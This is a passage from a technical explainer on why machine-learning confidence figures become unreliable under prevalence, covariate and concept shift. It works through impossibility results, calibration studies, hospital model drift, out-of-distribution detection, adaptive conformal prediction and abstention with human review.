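A system can pass a fair test on good data and still mislead its operators a year later or in another hospital. Let x be the input and y the right answer, or class. Any collection of cases has a mix of inputs, P(x), and a chance of each answer given the input, P(y | x). It also has a prevalence for each class, P(y), and a mix of inputs within each class, P(x | y). Covariate shift, prevalence shift and concept shift differ in which of these stay fixed, and in how well they can be detected from unlabelled data, meaning new inputs without their right answers.

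### When a class becomes rarer

In a prevalence shift, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose developers build a scan reader using data in which half the patients are ill, and it outputs "ill, 90%" for 45% of the ill patients and 5% of the healthy ones. A screening programme then uses it on the general public, of whom 1 in 100 is ill. If scans of ill and healthy people look the same as they did in the original data, the system will still flag 45% of the ill and 5% of the healthy.

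| People scanned | Ill and flagged at 90% | Healthy and flagged at 90% | Share of flagged people who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, half of them ill | 2,250 | 250 | 90% |
| 10,000, 1 in 100 ill | 45 | 495 | 8% |

The general rule uses odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance that it doesn't happen:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

A 90% chance of illness is odds of 9:1. When prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, the prevalence odds fall from 1:1 to 1:99, which divides the odds that a flagged person is ill by 99. The new odds are 9:99, or 1:11, which is a chance of 8.3%. The system now flags 11 healthy people for every ill one, all at 90% confidence.

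An operator who tracked only overall accuracy would miss the problem. If the system answers "healthy" for everyone it doesn't flag, its accuracy rises from 70% to 94.5%, because nearly everyone is now healthy. Its "healthy" answers used to be right 63% of the time and are now right 99.4% of the time, so the old figure for them is much too low. The old figure for flagged cases is much too high.

Operators can detect a prevalence shift from unlabelled data, provided that nothing else has changed. The share of people flagged drops from 25% to 5.4%. If π is the new share of ill people, the flagged share should be 0.45π + 0.05(1 − π), which equals 0.054 when π = 0.01. The estimate is rough when the illness is rare. Even with 10,000 scans, chance variation in the number flagged moves the estimate by about 1.1 percentage points either way, so a true prevalence of 1% could give an estimate anywhere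 from 0 to about 2%.

*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts which children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, will develop medium or giant aneurysms in the arteries of the heart. These aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of the patients in Suzhou and 9.7% of those in Fuzhou, and the researchers attributed the model's miscalibration to this difference. They corrected the model by changing only its intercept, a constant added to the logarithm of the odds, which serves the same purpose as b in Platt scaling. If affected children have the same mix of characteristics in both cities, and unaffected children do too, then by the odds rule a 10% risk in Suzhou corresponds to a 33% risk in Fuzhou.

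### When the mix of inputs changes

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. A system that assigned each answer its true chance of being correct would remain calibrated under any mix of inputs. Real systems assign the same confidence to answers with different chances of being correct, and that confidence matches their average accuracy only for the old mix. In the earlier grouping-loss example, a system assigned 80% confidence to every scan. It was right on all the sharp scans and 60% of the blurred ones, and each kind made up half the total. If blurred scans rise to 90% of the total, the system's accuracy falls to 64% (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6), while its confidence stays at 80%.

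Reweighting could in principle correct this without new labels. Developers weight each old case by P(x) under the new conditions divided by P(x) under the old ones, so that kinds of cases that have become more common count for more. Each blurred scan gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each sharp one gets 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. On 1,000 held-out scans, the weighted accuracy is (500 × 0.2 × 1 + 500 × 1.8 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 64%, which is the correct figure for the new mix.

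The method works only if the old data contain enough of each kind of new input. If 10 of the 1,000 held-out scans were blurred, each would count 90 times, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. If none were blurred, there would be nothing to reweight, as with the overhead views in the Air Force test.

Unlabelled data can show that the mix has changed, although this is harder to detect for photographs than for a short list of categories. Reweighting also assumes that the relation between input and answer has stayed the same, which unlabelled data can't show. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the danger with a pair of examples. In one version, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The right answer is "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" again above 0.9. The classifier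 can only choose a cutoff, answering "yes" below it and "no" above it. Its best choice on the old data is 0.7, which gets 10% of cases wrong.

Because all the new inputs lie above 0.9, reweighting ignores the old cases below 0.9 and moves the cutoff to 1. If the right answer above 0.9 is still "yes", the reweighted classifier gets every new case right and the original gets every one wrong. If the right answer there has changed to "no", the reverse is true. The developers have the same labelled data and the same new inputs either way, so they can't tell whether reweighting will help or hurt.

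### One set of inputs, two explanations

A change in the inputs doesn't show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose half the patients in the old data were ill, and a shadow appeared on the scans of 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones. A patient with a shadow therefore had a 90% chance of being ill. In a new clinic, shadows appear on 18% of scans instead of 50%.

If this is a covariate shift, the relation between shadow and illness is unchanged, so a shadow still means a 90% chance of illness. If it's a prevalence shift, the share of ill patients must have fallen to 10%. Of every 100 patients, 9 are then ill with a shadow and 9 are healthy with one, so a shadow means a 50% chance of illness. The scans are the same under both explanations.

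*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for inputs drawn from two overlapping bell curves. Every classifier has a different error rate under the two explanations, so any method that estimates the error correctly for one will be wrong for the other. Outside knowledge can sometimes settle which explanation is right. For example, a doctor who knows that the earlier patients all had symptoms and the new ones are healthy volunteers has good reason to suspect a prevalence shift.

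### Two worlds with the same inputs

Concept shift changes P(y | x), but P(x) can stay the same. For example, a spam filter's user may start to want a shop's newsletters even though the incoming email hasn't changed. When P(x) stays the same, unlabelled data can't reveal the shift.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 new inputs, each with 90% confidence. If conditions have not changed, 900 answers are right, but if the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, 500 are right. The inputs and the old data are the same in both cases, so any confidence figure the system computes from them must also be the same. Since the two accuracies are 40 points apart, that figure is at least 20 points off in one of the cases. Lowering the stated confidence to 70% minimizes the larger of the two errors, but leaves the figure 20 points off in both cases.

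The argument holds however the system computes its confidence figure, whether the system is an ensemble, a much larger network or a language model that reflects on its own answer. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the average errors in the two worlds still add up to at least 40 points.

Real changes seldom leave the inputs untouched. A new kind of fraud, for example, usually brings transactions that look a little different, and software may detect the difference. The worst case, in which the inputs stay the same, is therefore uncommon. But inputs can also change a great deal without affecting accuracy, so detecting strange inputs is at best a clue that the confidence figure has become wrong, and finding none doesn't prove that it is still right.

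Telling the two worlds apart takes information beyond the inputs and the old data. This can be knowledge that rules out one of the worlds, such as a law of physics that fixes the relation between a measurement and its cause, or a few right answers from the new conditions. If the operator checks 20 of the system's answers, about 18 should be right in the first world and 10 in the second. An operator who takes 15 or more right answers as a sign of the first world, and fewer as a sign of the second, will be wrong only 1 or 2% of the time. Feedback is therefore central to keeping a confidence figure reliable in use.

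### What the theorems assume

Ben-David and colleagues use the same kind of argument to prove theorems about a system's answers. In their setting, a learning program receives labelled cases from the old conditions and unlabelled inputs from the new ones, and has to produce a classifier for the new cases. They consider three assumptions:

- **Similar inputs:** the old and new inputs are close on a measure of distance suited to the type of classifier.
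- **A shared rule:** some classifier of that type makes few errors under both the old and the new conditions.
- **Covariate shift:** the relation between input and answer hasn't changed.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared rule are together enough for learning to succeed. But if only one of these conditions holds alongside covariate shift, then for any learning program and any amount of data, there are cases where the program has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of the new answers wrong.

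The proof puts old inputs on the odd-numbered points of a fine grid and new inputs on the even-numbered points. No input occurs in both sets, so the old data don't determine the answers on the even points, which could all be "yes" or all be "no". Whatever the program answers, its error rates in these two cases add up to 100%. The assumption of covariate shift, that the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged, is therefore useful by itself only where the same inputs recur. The same set of answers to five yes-or-no questions recurs constantly, but two photographs are almost never identical, so a network also has to rely on similar pictures having similar answers.

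These theorems show that covariate shift and just one of the other assumptions are not enough for a guarantee. They do not show that systems usually fail under new conditions, and the researchers observe that adaptation works in practice. Unlike the two-worlds argument, which is about the confidence attached to wrong answers, the theorems are about the wrong answers themselves.

Garg and colleagues consider someone who knows the full old distribution, including its labels, and the distribution of the new inputs, but has no new labels. They prove that this person can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy under the new conditions if, and only if, they can also work out the new P(y | x). No single method can therefore estimate accuracy from unlabelled data for every kind of shift. Some methods work for a covariate shift in which the old data include every kind of new input, and others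 for a prevalence shift, but somebody has to know which kind of shift has occurred.

In their experiments on ordinary changes, the average confidence of an image network after temperature scaling differed from its accuracy by 6 percentage points on freshly collected versions of ImageNet. The gap was 22 to 30 points when the classes contained subgroups absent from training, as when a network that has learned "dog" from some breeds is shown others. The researchers also tested their own estimator. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out answers above it equals the system's accuracy on those answers, then uses the share of new answers above the threshold as its estimate of the new accuracy. This estimate was off by only 0.8 points on the fresh ImageNet pictures, but by 7 to 18 points on the unfamiliar subgroups. Estimates from unlabelled data can thus be very good when the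 change is mild, but are much worse when it introduces new kinds of case.

### A limit that applies without any shift

Even when old and new cases come independently from the same distribution, conformal prediction's guarantee holds only on average if nothing else is known about that distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

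Earlier proofs, which Barber's group restates, show that no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual combination of patient characteristics. Where the characteristics vary continuously, a method with this guarantee would have to give ranges of infinite average length. Barber and colleagues therefore consider a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then affect at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if they all fell within one tenth of the patients, 95% of that tenth would still be covered. This requires very wide ranges, and the researchers prove that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

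This limit matters under covariate shift because a new clinic may treat only people under 25. The relation between input and answer can be the same there, but a group that was once a small share of patients now makes up all of them. To keep its coverage under any new mix of patients without being told the mix, a method would have to cover every group separately, which the proofs rule out for ranges narrow enough to be useful. The researchers show that guarantees are still possible for a restricted collection of groups, such as patients similar to a given individual. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes other ways to work around the limit, by either accepting a weaker guarantee or assuming more about the data.

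### The 2019 tests on distorted images

The theorems describe the worst case, so experiments are needed to show how confidence figures behave under milder changes. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an influential early comparison, tested raw softmax confidence, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and ensembles of ten networks, along with versions of dropout and variational inference that save computation by applying only to the last layer. The researchers distorted photographs in 16 ways, including blur, each at five intensities. They knew the right answers because a blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog.

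Accuracy and calibration both got worse as distortion increased, with every method tested. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on undistorted and slightly distorted pictures, but its ECE rose sharply as the distortion grew. Ensembles did best under strong distortion, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help at medium or high distortion, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come just from more computing capacity.

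The researchers also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing some of its inputs with random values. Temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score on the altered data than no correction. A temperature fitted on familiar cases contains no information about the new ones, so it can move confidence in the wrong direction.

To test wholly unfamiliar inputs, the study used pictures of letters on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. Most methods gave high confidence that each letter was some digit. Variational inference gave lower confidence, but the researchers found it hard to make it work on larger networks. The problem was less severe for networks trained on posts from online discussion groups, where most methods gave their lowest confidence on text from an entirely different source. A network's confidence may therefore drop on wholly unfamiliar inputs in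 one field but not in another, and operators need to test it to find out.

### Whether newer models hold up better

Artificial blur is a convenient test, but it may not resemble how images differ between hospitals. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested real changes, including new scanners, new ways of staining tissue and different locations for wildlife cameras. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. On both familiar and shifted data, models fine-tuned from foundation models (networks pretrained on very large and varied datasets) were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch.

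Ensembles remained among the best methods, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models did best. Correcting each network's confidence before averaging the predictions worked better under shift than correcting the average. That order tends to leave an ensemble underconfident on familiar data, and the underconfidence probably offsets some of the overconfidence that comes with a shift. Several recent corrections designed for shift were not clearly better than simple ones. For a single network, the most robust approach was to add a few unrelated pictures of textures to the held-out cases used for the correction. Gains under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data, so developers have to decide which conditions matter more.

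Hekler and colleagues found a similar cancellation in the newest single networks, which start out underconfident. Suppose a network's confidence averages 80% and it is right 86% of the time. If a shift reduces its accuracy to 80% and its confidence stays the same, the network becomes better calibrated without having detected the shift. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence that would otherwise offset a drop in accuracy. At the two strongest levels of distortion, the ECE of EVA, one of the newer networks, was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than with no correction.

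These advantages don't carry over to every field. On four sets of medical images, Hekler's group found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, in both older and newer designs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under three kinds of distortion, each at five intensities. In all 15 combinations, models pretrained on satellite data were overconfident and had a larger ECE than general-purpose models. They were also no more accurate. The researchers caution that the pretraining data may not be the cause, because the two groups of models may also have differed in how much their developers altered the training images.

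The common claim that larger pretrained models hold up better is therefore only partly right. Broad pretraining helps in most of these tests, probably because fewer inputs are then new to the network. There is less evidence that size helps. The wider networks that Ovadia and colleagues trained did no better, and some of the foundation models in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues were about as big as one of the designs trained from scratch. The two-worlds argument still applies to any pretrained model, because pretraining happens before the change.

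### Changing the system's own settings

A confidence figure can also become wrong even when the inputs and the right answers stay the same, because the people who run a language model often change its settings after testing it. They may store its weights less precisely to save memory (quantization), or change its temperature, which divides the raw scores just as temperature scaling does. Both change the model's probabilities, and so any figure calculated from them.

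Suppose a model gives the three options of a question raw scores of 4, 3 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. At 0.5, they are 0.88, 0.12 and almost 0, so confidence in the first option rises by 16 points although the raw scores are the same. Suppose also that developers calibrated conformal prediction at a temperature of 1, and the resulting rule puts every option with a probability of at least 0.20 in the prediction set. The set contains the first two options at a temperature of 1 but only the first at 0.5. If the second option is right, lowering the temperature removes the correct answer from the set.

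Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured the effect with eight small language models, four question sets and twelve settings (three levels of precision at four temperatures each). The target was 90% coverage. The results below are for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with models deployed using 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5.

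| Settings when developers set up conformal prediction | Sets that contained the right answer |
|---|---|
| Same as in use | 90.2% |
| Different from those in use, on average | 63.9% |
| Different from those in use, worst case | 50.8% |

On average, an operator who relied on the 90% would have been wrong about four times as often as expected, and a test with matching settings would not have revealed the problem. The effect varied greatly between models and question sets: some mismatches did little harm, and some raised coverage above the target. The failures were concentrated at low temperatures, and coarse quantization made them worse. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters and chose from fixed lists of answers, so the numbers may differ for large models that write free text.

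This kind of shift is much easier to handle than a change in the world, because whoever runs the system knows the settings and can repeat the adjustment for each combination. But an operator who uses a model through an outside supplier may never learn that the settings have changed.

### Drift in hospital models

Medical researchers use the term calibration drift for predictions that become less reliable over time. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* used several years of records to compare two versions of a model that predicts whether a child arriving at an emergency department will be admitted to the hospital. One version was retrained weekly and the other was never updated. The version without updates had an ECE of 0.052, compared with 0.031 for the retrained version, and a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.113. Its calibration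 intercept, which should be 0, was 0.321, compared with 0.034. Taken alone, an intercept of 0.321 means the real odds of admission are 1.38 times the stated odds, so a stated 20% is really about 26%. This error is moderate, but it could leave a hospital short of beds if staff added up the predictions to plan for the day.

Many changes in the underlying data can produce a simple error in a model's predictions. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined a registry of intensive care patients in Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020. Of 37 factors associated with death, 15 had associations that differed significantly between periods, even after adjustment for the other factors. A model fitted to earlier patients still distinguished later patients who died from those who survived about as well as before. The only error was that its predicted risks were too high,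 apparently because the changes in individual factors partly cancelled out. The researchers call this level drift, which a new baseline risk can correct, and distinguish it from structural drift, which requires refitting the model.

Moving a model to a new region can harm its calibration more than a decade of use in the same region. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a thyroid cancer model on patients from a different area. The model's AUROC was close to 0.90, but only about 61 cases of cancer resistant to radioactive iodine treatment occurred for every 100 it predicted. Its calibration slope was 0.304 instead of 1, which means that its high risk estimates were much too high relative to its low ones, and lowering every prediction by the same amount would not fix that.

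The Silesian predictions could have become too high because care improved, making patients with the same test results more likely to survive. That would be a concept shift. If better care divided every patient's odds of death by the same number, changing one constant in the model would correct the predictions, as it does after a prevalence shift. But patients would look the same on arrival as before, so the hospital could discover the change only by counting deaths.

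## Keeping confidence figures reliable in use

Checking confidence figures against outcomes is the surest way to discover that they have become wrong, but outcomes are often slow or expensive to collect. So organisations usually begin with safeguards that need only the inputs, such as a detector for unfamiliar cases, and add others as labelled cases come in.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector scores each new input for how unusual it looks. If the score passes a threshold, the software hides the confidence figure and warns the operator. Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. They can compute the score in several ways:

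- **Distance:** before it chooses a class, a network turns each input into a list of numbers called features. The score is the distance from the new input's features to the average features of the nearest class.
- **Confidence:** the score is high when the network's top probability is low.
- **Disagreement:** the score is high when the networks in an ensemble give different answers.
- **Density:** a separate model, trained on familiar inputs without their labels, estimates how probable the new input is.

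These methods assume that a model's features for unfamiliar inputs will differ from its features for the kinds of inputs it was trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that they often don't. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. The distance method separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

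Methods based on confidence also did badly. Across 14 image networks, with the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, they missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. In two tests with a language model that classified pairs of sentences, they missed more than 90% of unfamiliar inputs. One test used the same task with sentences from another source, so the model may have classified some of the missed inputs correctly.

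Disagreement can become less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as training data grow, because the networks in an ensemble agree more and can come to agree about those inputs too. When Li and colleagues gave a Bayesian model more familiar data, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Density fails because unfamiliar inputs can fall where familiar ones are common. For example, if familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centred on 2, a value of 1 is quite ordinary for a familiar input but equally likely for an unfamiliar one.

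Developers can also add an "anything else" class and train the network on examples of strange inputs. This works when the strange inputs it later receives resemble those examples. One network was trained on the classes "keyboard", "porcupine" and "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice.

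Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 scans a month, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its detector passes 95% of the familiar scans and catches 40 of the unfamiliar ones. Staff get 535 warnings, 495 of them false, and 60 unfamiliar scans go through with an ordinary confidence figure. The staff will soon notice the false warnings, but they will notice the misses only if somebody also examines a random sample of the scans that passed.

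No detector can avoid such misses for every kind of unfamiliar input. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if some training method that sees only familiar cases approaches the lowest achievable error as it sees more of them, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. Detection is not learnable in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, because the same input could then belong to either group.

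Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. In that case, ordinary fully connected networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that detection can remain unlearnable even under a looser definition of learning. But Fang and colleagues also prove that it is learnable in some practical settings, such as when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. Their results support Lin's doubt that any universal method would catch inputs like his dolphin. They also give developers a reason to test a detector on the particular kinds of strange input they expect, and to limit their claims about it to those kinds.

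### Correcting for a known shift

A warning that conditions have changed doesn't correct the confidence figure. If the organisation knows what kind of shift has occurred, it can sometimes correct the figure without newly labelled data.

Correcting confidence figures for a prevalence shift requires the new prevalence of each class. With two classes, the share of flagged cases is enough to estimate the new prevalence. With more classes, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses the system's confusion matrix, a table of how often the system gives each answer to cases of each true class. Software counts the answers the system now gives and solves for the mix of classes that would produce them. The odds rule then converts the old confidence figures into new ones.

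*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested such corrections on medical images. Calibration error grew with the gap between the old and new prevalence. Temperature scaling did not fix the error because it raises or lowers confidence in every class together. When an illness becomes rarer, confidence in "ill" should fall while confidence in "healthy" rises. A correction that used the new prevalence fixed the error, even when the estimate of that prevalence was somewhat wrong.

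The estimate assumes that cases in each class look the same as before. Occasionally an impossible result shows that this assumption is false. In the earlier screening example, the system flagged 45% of ill people and 5% of healthy ones, so the flagged share should lie between 5% and 45% at any prevalence. If it drops to 3%, the formula gives a prevalence of −5%, and something other than prevalence must have changed. But most violations of the assumption give a plausible number. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) advises that it is never safe to estimate prevalence with a classifier trained on another dataset unless people label some of the new cases.

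For a covariate shift, developers reweight the held-out cases to match the new mix of inputs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended this to conformal prediction. The ordinary method counts every held-out case equally when setting the threshold, whereas the weighted version goes up the sorted results until the cases so far hold 90% of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight, and sets the threshold there.

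To estimate the weights, developers train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, that input's weight is p / (1 − p). An input with an 80% chance of being new counts four times as much as one with a 50% chance.

A test of weighting used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections and 5,000 random splits of the data. The target was for 90% of predicted ranges to contain the right value. Changing the mix of test cases lowered the actual share from 90.2% to 82.2%. Weighting restored it to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. However, each case had only five input measurements, and weights are much harder to estimate for images.

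Weighting also reduces the effective amount of evidence. A common estimate of the effective number of cases is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. In the earlier blurred-scan example, with weights of 1.8 and 0.2, the 1,000 held-out scans count as about 610 cases. If only 10 of them had been blurred, the recalculated weights would be much more uneven, and the scans would count as about 12 cases.

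Reweighting held-out cases to match a shift reduces the effective sample size, but the loss is smaller when the shift affects few cases. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the example of a subgroup that grows from 0.05% of cases to about 1%. Each held-out case from that subgroup gets a weight of about 21, so a worst-case calculation would treat 1,000 held-out cases as equivalent to 48. A sharper analysis gives about 190, because the subgroup is still small compared with a permitted miss rate of 5%.

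Very large weights are a sign of trouble. In the wing-section experiment, one type of classifier sometimes gave a 100% probability that an input was new, which made the input's weight infinite. The researchers capped the probability at 99%, which capped the weight at 99. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) studies such caps because results can otherwise vary greatly from one sample to the next. A cap reduces this variation but adds some bias.

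Other errors leave no such sign. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that there is still no way to check when estimated weights can be trusted, and that a classifier with more accurate weights can give a worse result. The weights also don't show whether the relation between input and answer has also changed. By the two-worlds argument, finding that out requires outside knowledge or new labels.

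### Learning from outcomes

An organisation that regularly learns the right answers can correct the confidence figure without knowing what kind of shift has occurred. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who sees each outcome can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent to make the forecasts fail.

The forecaster has to choose forecasts partly at random. If the forecasts are predictable, an opponent who controls the weather can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points. If the forecaster picks at random between, say, 49% and 51%, the opponent can't tell in advance which side of 50% the forecast will be on.

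Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof. If the opponent had to reveal the probability of rain before each forecast, the forecaster could round it to the nearest 5% and be calibrated to within about the size of the rounding. According to the minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, a player who may randomise can do as well on average without seeing the other's strategy first. So some forecasting rule must do equally well without the advance notice.

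The rule needs no knowledge of the weather, so a forecaster who follows it can be calibrated without any discrimination.

Reducing calibration error also takes many cases. Under a bound from 1998, the guaranteed average error shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as many. Researchers took more than two decades to improve on this bound. In *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, Dai and Fishelson (2026) proved the first improvement of a definite size, which reduces the factor of eight to about 7.8. These bounds apply to the worst possible sequence of cases, and real conditions are usually less difficult.

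Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, apply feedback to conformal prediction with one line of arithmetic. The system keeps a working error level, which sets how large its sets of answers are, and after each outcome it computes

new level = old level + step × (target − miss),

where miss is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. After one miss the level goes from 10% to 9.1%, and the next set is likely to be larger. Nine hits bring it back to 10%. The level can therefore settle only if about one set in ten misses.

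This holds for any sequence of cases. For the same target and step, starting from a level of 10%, the average miss rate after T cases is within 91/T of the target, which is about 9 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 after 10,000. With a larger step, the method reacts faster, but the sets swing between too large and too small.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, predicting a range for each day's volatility with a step of 0.005. The adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks they examined, and they presented four on which a fixed level clearly failed. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, the fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one kept coverage close to 90% over rolling periods of 500 trading days.

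### What the long run leaves out

Long-run accuracy guarantees little about the next case. Suppose conditions change so much that the right answer is never in the sets the system normally returns. Twelve misses in a row take the working level from 10% to below zero, where the system returns every possible answer. Those sets can't miss, so the level rises by 0.1 percentage points each time until it is above zero again, and the next set misses. From then on, nine of every ten sets contain all possible answers and the tenth is wrong. The system hits its 90% target exactly but is useless to the operator. An operator could detect this failure from the size of the sets, but not from the miss rate.

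The average can also hide failures for a group of people, just as a system could meet a 95% target while missing every rare scan. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, raised this problem at a workshop on AI for the US Army in September 2022. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), Roth said that calibrating separately for each group is one remedy, but that the groups people care about often overlap.

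Roth described an algorithm that takes a list of overlapping groups and adjusts its thresholds as outcomes arrive. The gap between actual and target coverage shrinks towards zero in every group on the list, whatever the sequence of cases. The technical paper, *Online Multivalid Learning* by Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), allows an opponent to choose the cases. Roth told the workshop that the method tolerates unanticipated shifts and gives narrower ranges, because it doesn't have to hold out data. When another participant asked whether narrower ranges mattered in practice, Roth said they had led to different decisions in some real cases.

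Tolerating a shift here means recovering from it as outcomes come in. The first cases after a change can still go wrong, and a small group recovers slowly because it supplies few outcomes. Suppose an organisation ran the simpler adaptive update separately for a group that makes up 1% of 10,000 cases. With only 100 outcomes, the bound on that group's average miss rate would be 91 percentage points, which gives the group no protection.

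The adaptive update also assumes that the system learns each outcome before it handles the next case. Departures from this have different effects:

- **Delay:** if a hospital sees 100 patients a day and results take 30 days, about 3,000 patients pass before the first correction after a change.
- **Rarity:** if one case in 1,000 is a cancer, 10,000 outcomes include only about ten cancers, too few to show whether the system is missing more of them than before.
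- **Selection:** if outcomes arrive only for patients whom doctors decide to test, the update may calibrate the system for those patients alone, as with the skin moles.

Some events happen only once, so nobody can measure their frequency. Roth (2025), in *Task Specific Uncertainty Quantification*, contrasts coin flips with the question of whether Canada would become the 51st US state before July. Researchers can still pool many one-off forecasts by the same person, as psychologist Philip Tetlock did with political and economic forecasts from 1985 to 2005. In a passage quoted by Foster and Vohra, Tetlock reports that optimists gave 65% to hopeful ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. Because they had to wait ten years for each answer, those forecasters had little chance to correct themselves.

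### Letting the system abstain

When an organisation can't improve the confidence figure, abstention can limit the damage. The system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes other cases to a person. A higher threshold means fewer errors among the answers but more work for people. Suppose a calibrated system handles 1,000 cases, with 98% confidence on 500 of them, 85% on 300 and 60% on 200. If it answered them all, about 135 answers would be wrong. With a threshold of 80%, it would pass 200 cases to people and get about 55 of the other 800 wrong. With a threshold of 90%, it would pass on 500 cases and get about 10 of the other 500 wrong.

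| Cases the system answers | Errors among them | Error rate | Cases left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 135 | 13.5% | 0 |
| The 800 at 85% or above | 55 | 6.9% | 200 |
| The 500 at 98% | 10 | 2.0% | 500 |

The gain from abstention comes entirely from discrimination, since a system that gave every answer the same confidence would have to answer everything or nothing. Abstention also works only if someone is available to take the extra cases and can handle them better than the system. If nobody is available, a visible queue builds up. A shift that makes the system confidently wrong is harder to notice, because the share of cases it passes on may not change.

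Google ran into the first problem with a system that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, the system was 90% accurate in the laboratory and could give a result in 10 minutes, while patients in Thailand could otherwise wait up to 10 weeks. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed the system in use at eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses.

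The system did not grade images below a quality standard, and Beede and colleagues report that 21% of the images fell below it. They describe a conflict between this standard and the images that low-resource clinics could produce. At first, an ungradable image led to an automatic referral. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes a revised protocol in which eye specialists review these images instead.

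Lowering the standard would have produced more answers, but the laboratory accuracy did not show how accurate the system would be on images that poor. To justify a lower standard, the developers would have needed specialists to label a sample of rejected images so they could measure how often the system was right on them.

In a later and larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, regional specialists reread every image as a safety measure. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred because of disease, an ungradable image or poor eyesight. Such a programme needs enough specialists for nearly a third of its patients, however accurate the system is on the rest.

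### Why rain forecasts are a favourable case

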